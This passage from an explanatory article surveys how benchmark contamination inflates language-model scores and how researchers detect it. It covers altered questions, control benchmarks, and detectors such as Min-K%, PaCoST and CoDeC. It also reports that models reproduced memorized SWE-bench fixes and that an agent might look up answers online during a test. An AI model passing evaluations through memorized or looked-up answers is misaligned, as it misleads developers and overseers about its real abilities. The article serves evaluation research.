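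These comparisons are of little use for current models, which solve nearly all of GSM8K, leaving little room for a gap. Newer tests often use recent problems, such as the June 2026 mathematics problems in Anthropic's September system card, but no older test matches them, so their scores don't show whether the score on any older benchmark was too high.

New problems can also resemble the training data. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50 to something in the training data, although all the complexes were released later. In the *PoseBusters* benchmark, 87% of complexes exceed that level, which may explain why co-folding models score so well on it.

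Even a perfectly matched test with no duplicates in the training data can't detect inflation if the gains extend to new items of the same kind. Olmo 3's gain on MuSR would probably extend to newly generated mysteries, so a test made of them would show no inflation.

### Questions with something changed

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. For example, a question might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and travels for 85 minutes. If a tester shortens the journey to 50 minutes, the correct answer changes from 11:05 to 10:30, and a model that still answers 11:05 has probably memorized the original. The tester could also change a premise of the original question by adding that the clocks go back an hour during the journey, so that the train arrives at 10:05 local time. Repeating the old answer is stronger evidence of memorization than making some other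 mistake, because a confusing question can also cause ordinary mistakes.

Co-folding models make comparable errors. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that small changes to a ligand can alter how it binds, while the models return, with high confidence, a position from their training data. They also cite experiments in which others mutated a protein's pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind, but the models' predictions did not reflect the change.

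Changes to benchmark questions have to make memorized answers useless without turning the questions into a different test. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how well 20 published ways of altering questions do this, using two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which a clean model and a contaminated version of it get the same result.

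Both measures compare results question by question, because averages can mislead. Suppose a clean model solves only questions 1 and 2 of a five-question test, then only 4 and 5 after someone alters all five questions. Its score is 40% both times, but only question 3 gave the same result, so the fidelity is 0.2 and the altered test may be measuring something else. A fall in a contaminated model's score doesn't show that the changes worked either, because they may have removed the benefit of memorization or just made the questions harder.

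To measure resistance, the team needed models in both states. They began with ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that three contamination detectors, including one based on the models' own probabilities, had judged clean on all five benchmarks. They then contaminated each model in two ways. The mild version mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained on them once. The heavy version trained on the benchmark alone, three times over. Here are some of the results for MMLU, averaged over the ten models:

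| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions testing recall of the same topics | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Small changes left the test mostly intact but hardly reduced the contaminated models' advantage, while large changes reduced it more but altered what the questions measured. A fidelity of 0.655 is lower than it may look, because a model that solved 60% of the questions on each of two unrelated tests would have matching results on 52% of them by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

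None of the 20 methods combined high fidelity with high resistance across the benchmarks. Sixteen of them aim to keep a question's meaning, and none of these improved resistance significantly on all five benchmarks. The other four generate new questions from the old ones. They improved resistance significantly on both benchmarks where the team tried them, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77.

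RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, may only look like an exception. Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance under heavy contamination from 0.597 to 0.959, with a fidelity of 0.962. But a clean model probably gets most of these questions wrong in any language. If it fails both before and after translation, fidelity is high whether or not the translated question is a good substitute.

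Some altered questions were faulty. One original question asked at what age you can vote, and the correct answer was that it depends on the country. The method that combines six changes added that the voter was in the United States, which made that answer wrong. Another method turned a question about the products of a single chemical reaction into a request to compare that reaction with others of the same kind, which is much harder. Checking for such errors by hand cancels much of the work saved by altering questions instead of writing new ones.

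Sun, Wang and colleagues contaminated the models with the benchmark itself, so they did not test the methods against reworded duplicates. Those may be harder to counter, because a model that has learned a solution can apply it to new wording or new numbers. Low resistance can also reflect real learning. If training on the leaked questions made a model better at the subject, it would solve more of the altered questions than the clean model, and the resistance measure would count each extra correct answer as a failure of the method.

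### A second test of the same skill

A control benchmark can show whether a gain extends beyond the original test. Its purpose is similar to that of a second pair of PCR primers placed where the pseudogenes differ from the gene.

*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* shows how well this can work when researchers control the data. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The researchers divided proteins into training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them. They then pretrained models on data that overlapped with the test set to varying degrees, keeping everything else the same. Overlap made the models much better at finding known functional regions in the test proteins but hardly changed their results on the validation proteins, so a developer who watched only the validation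 results would not have noticed the gain.

Language model benchmarks rarely come in such well-matched pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. The model did not score well above chance on TrueDetective, their own control for MuSR. Each TrueDetective score also had a standard error of 3.3 points, so the change between two scores is uncertain by about nine points either way. Olmo 3 gained one point on TrueDetective after training on rewritten mysteries, which could mean no real gain or a sizeable one.

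Qwen3 8B improved modestly on TrueDetective after training on a mixture that contained MuSR duplicates, so its gain on MuSR may have come partly from better reasoning about mysteries. A control on which the model already scores near chance or nearly 100% could not show such an improvement.

A rise on the control can also reflect either real improvement or contamination of the control. Olmo 3 improved on HumanEval, the control, after training on reworded MBPP tasks, which suggests that it had become better at Python. But both benchmarks consist of short programming tasks, and some of the reworded MBPP tasks may have been near-duplicates of HumanEval items. A tester should therefore search the training data for duplicates of the control before relying on it.

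The choice of control also determines what counts as a real gain. Another set of basic Python problems would show whether a model has learned more than the MBPP items, while a set of large software projects would test a much broader claim. A model that does not improve on the large projects may still have improved at basic problems.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have copied the answer to a problem that no one had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version in the language Lean followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little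 room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The models had presumably learned many published techniques that were useful for the proof, as a human mathematician would have. But specialists had been looking for a proof for 35 years, so it is very unlikely that the training data contained a finished one they had missed. The result therefore shows a skill beyond copying an answer.

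An episode from October 2025 shows why it matters to search for earlier answers. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in the existing literature rather than solving the problems itself, though the search was useful to Bloom and other mathematicians.

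Lean could not have settled that dispute, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. To establish that a proof is new, someone has to search for near-duplicates, possibly in old papers with different terms and notation. A search that finds none is more convincing for a famous conjecture, whose solution many experts would have noticed, than for a minor problem that someone may have solved in passing decades ago.

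Open problems also do not provide a success rate unless someone records the failures. Five solved problems could come from ten attempts or five hundred. Organisers could get a rate by fixing a list of problems in advance and publishing every attempt. But that rate would apply to research mathematics, and a benchmark of school arithmetic or murder mysteries tests different kinds of problems. Even if a model can prove a major conjecture, near-duplicates may still account for ten points of its score on such a benchmark.

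## Can contamination be detected without the training data?

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for duplicates. They can still test a model for traces of the data, such as unusual confidence in a benchmark's wording or the ability to complete a half-hidden question. Some of these tests need only the model's answers, while others need the probabilities it assigns to each token, which are often unavailable for closed models.

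### How probable is the test text?

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it learns from. Membership inference uses this to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest score is the average loss,

L = −(1/T) Σ log Pₜ,

where T is the number of tokens in the text and Pₜ is the probability of token *t* given the tokens before it. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text.

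In the question about a train whose journey takes 85 minutes, the number 85 is hard to predict. A model that has never seen the question might give it a probability of 0.02, which adds 3.9 to the sum. After training on an exact copy, the model might give it a probability of 0.6, which adds 0.5. Most of the other words are fairly easy to predict with or without that training. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes two refinements. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, such as the 85. The zlib ratio adjusts the loss for how much a compression program can shrink the text, because repetitive text is easy for any model to predict.

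These scores are weak evidence about any single item. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that they perform near chance when the seen and unseen texts are random samples from the same source. Higher published figures often reflect differences between the two sets of texts. In one experiment in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier that did not use the model could tell them apart almost perfectly.

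Dataset inference pools weak signals of contamination from many items. It compares the benchmark with a reference set that the model has certainly not seen, using a t-test to check whether the signals are stronger for the benchmark than chance would explain. The two sets must otherwise be alike, which is hard to arrange for an existing benchmark.

### Confidence in an item and its paraphrase

PaCoST makes its own reference set by paraphrasing each item. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, first let the model answer both versions. They then ask it whether each answer is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. If *d* is the confidence on the original minus the confidence on the paraphrase, the test statistic for *n* items is

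t = d̄ / (s/√*n*),

where d̄ is the mean of the differences and s is their standard deviation. Here is an invented example with five items:

| Item | Original | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The mean difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.039, so t = 0.05/(0.039/√5), or about 2.8. A clean model would produce a value this high only about 2% of the time, so PaCoST would report contamination.

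Zhang and colleagues tested PaCoST by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on the answers to 1,000 new multiple-choice questions. In both models, it flagged those questions but not the questions left out of the training. Min-K%, applied to the full text, detected only 2% of the contaminated questions in one of the models, because the training had not covered the questions' wording.

They then applied PaCoST to ten released models and six benchmarks. Of the 60 combinations, 24 gave a significant result, when chance alone would produce about three. However, human reviewers judged about a tenth of the sampled paraphrases faulty, and a garbled question can lower even an uncontaminated model's confidence. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also warns that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. It found many cases in which models failed the original question but solved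 a paraphrase. Such differences should mostly cancel out over hundreds of items, unless the paraphrases are consistently harder to understand.

### What a second item does to the first

Zawalski and colleagues' method, CoDeC, places another item from the same benchmark before the item being tested. If the model has not trained on the benchmark, the extra item usually helps it predict the tested item, making that item's text more probable. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little useful information and can disrupt what the model has memorized. The score is the percentage of items whose average log-probability falls when the extra item is added, so a fall for 170 of 200 items gives a score of 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a strong sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it.

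On models with known training data, CoDeC almost perfectly separated collections the models had trained on from newer ones. But it measures familiarity with a type of text more than with particular items. After a model trained on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. The method failed outright on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for conversation had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

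### Completing hidden text

A tester can also hide part of an item and ask the model to supply it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a version that shows the model the first 60% of each question and compares its continuation with the rest. ROUGE-L, the measure used, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

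For the train question, the test would show the model "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes" and hide the last six words, "85 minutes. When does it arrive?" A model that had never seen the question could continue with "two hours. When does it arrive?" and match four of the six words, a score of 0.67. Only reproducing "85 minutes" would suggest memory. The score therefore means little without scores on comparable items that the model cannot have seen.

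Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) made no such comparison in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question in 513 MMLU items, and concluded that six well-known models had memorized 72.5% of them on average. But they compared the word test with picking a word at random, although the word can often be guessed from context, as many people could do with "journey" in the train question. DeepSeek-R1 also answered only 29% of a sample of MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test setup.

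### Do the signals survive rewording?

A model that has learned from the question about Maria's roast may be able to solve the train question. But nothing in the roast question makes "85" more likely after "the journey takes", so the loss and completion tests should miss the connection. PaCoST can also fail, because it assumes the paraphrase is new to the model. If the training data contained a paraphrase, the model may be equally confident on both versions.

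Researchers have tested some of these methods on reworded text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes a test for whether a news text was in a model's training data. When the data contained only near-duplicates with much of the same wording, the test wrongly reported the original as present 88% of the time. With paraphrases, it did so only 10% of the time, not far above the 5% it was designed to allow. These errors are useful for detecting contamination, since near-duplicates count as contamination too, but the test missed most paraphrases. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) also found that detection became much worse when the training text had been paraphrased.

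More of the signal can survive when the model sees several copies. Shihab and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on four copies of each of 200 reading questions. The loss fell more on these questions than on held-out ones, by 1.01 times the normal spread between questions for exact copies and 0.70 times for paraphrases, but the difference was about zero when the model saw only the answers. In an earlier experiment, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that ten altered copies of a passage, each with about a third of its tokens replaced, left a clearer trace than one exact copy.

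CoDeC's results on reworded benchmarks are the most encouraging. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on rephrased versions of MMLU and GSM8K, and its CoDeC scores on the originals rose clearly. Fine-tuning on fresh questions of the same type might have raised them too, so the test does not show that CoDeC can recognise a semantic duplicate. None of these experiments used pairs of different problems that share an algorithm, as most of the CodeForces pairs do.

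### How reliable are the detectors?

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The detectors were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

Dataset inference did best under ideal conditions. With random samples from one large training corpus, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. A version that generates its own reference texts was right in only 12, because a benchmark-sized sample was too small to train a good generator. CoDeC was right in 16, because it flagged every sample, whether or not the model had seen it.

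The results were less convincing on real benchmarks. The developers of OLMo 2 had trained it on GSM8K's training questions, but not on its test questions or on either set from MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. Across three model sizes, dataset inference was right in 12 of 18 cases and CoDeC in 9, while answering "not trained on" every time would have been right in 15. Dataset inference wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP every time, perhaps because they differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used as the reference set.

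Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models and tested ten detectors on them. In some conditions most of the detectors did little better than guessing, although contamination had raised the models' scores considerably. The contaminated models were also more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which removes the difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions that the detectors depend on. Olmo 3's equal gains on seen and unseen murder mysteries would pose the same problem.

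### Audits of released models

Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models. Most scored well below the 80% threshold on common benchmarks, and the largest models scored very low. The researchers suggest that large models rely less on memorization, but the method may also be less sensitive to contamination in such models. In the OLMo 2 tests, CoDeC flagged GSM8K's training questions in the smallest model but missed them in the two larger ones, though all three had trained on them.

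Zarzecki and colleagues examined three model families whose training data is not fully public. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training questions in Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, but not in Google's Gemma 3. They infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on those questions. Their evidence for this is weak, because the same method failed to detect known training on a set of medical questions in every model they tried. A positive result would not have shown misconduct, since GSM8K's creators published those questions for training.

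Stronger evidence comes from models that reproduce details that could hardly be guessed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 programming tasks. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, and the model's fix must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or specific wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the exact change to a rule for valid usernames when given only the task's identifier.

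The other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. Having memorized the solution helps especially on such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an unstated parameter that the tests required.

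OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised the scores. GPT-5 could also see the correct fixes while asking its questions, although another model checked the strongest cases for leaked hints. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of recall there. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

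*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit of recent releases from November 2026, found base models that reproduced complete test questions and reference answers. Giving the models no credit for these items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. But this correction can be too large. Suppose a model would solve 70 of 100 items without contamination, but has memorized a representative 20 of the 100. It solves those 20 and 56 of the other 80, for a score of 76. Without credit for the memorized items, its score falls to 56, which is further from 70 than 76 is.

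The evidence is less clear for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well leading models found the files they needed to change in benchmark tasks and in matched tasks from outside the benchmark. The models did better on the benchmark tasks, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that training was the cause, because an agent may also find an answer online during the test.

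### What a positive or a negative result justifies

If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage that was not in its prompt, it has almost certainly trained on that passage or a close copy. This is the nearest counterpart to sequencing a PCR product. But sequencing identifies the molecules that produced the signal, while reproducing a benchmark item doesn't show that memory produced the score, because the model may have been able to solve the item anyway. A high CoDeC score or a significant t-test supports only the weaker conclusion that the model is unusually familiar with the benchmark or with similar text. That is a reason to search the training data or try a fresh test, but it doesn't show how many points to subtract from the model's score.

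A negative result is informative only if the test could have found the contamination. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *e* be the average difference in score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. With *m* items, the smallest contaminated share that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

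The next table applies this to the differences they measured in their small model, assuming a large supply of clean items for comparison. The last column is for a benchmark of 164 items, the size of HumanEval.

| Training text | *e* | Items needed to detect 10% contamination | Smallest detectable share with 164 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.01 | about 610 | 19% |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | about 1,260 | 28% |
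| Same words in shuffled order | 0.44 | about 3,190 | 44% |

These figures are probably optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on small samples, the tests detected contamination less often than predicted in all nine cases. A large model that saw a duplicate once, early in training, may also retain a much weaker trace. If *e* were 0.1, the formula would give a share of 194% for 164 items. The test then could not reliably detect contamination even if every item had a duplicate, so a negative result would be no reason to trust the score.

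Benchmark authors could make later audits easier by withholding a random sample of items when they publish the rest, as *Excess Separability* recommends. The published and withheld items would then differ only by chance, which would solve dataset inference's main problem.
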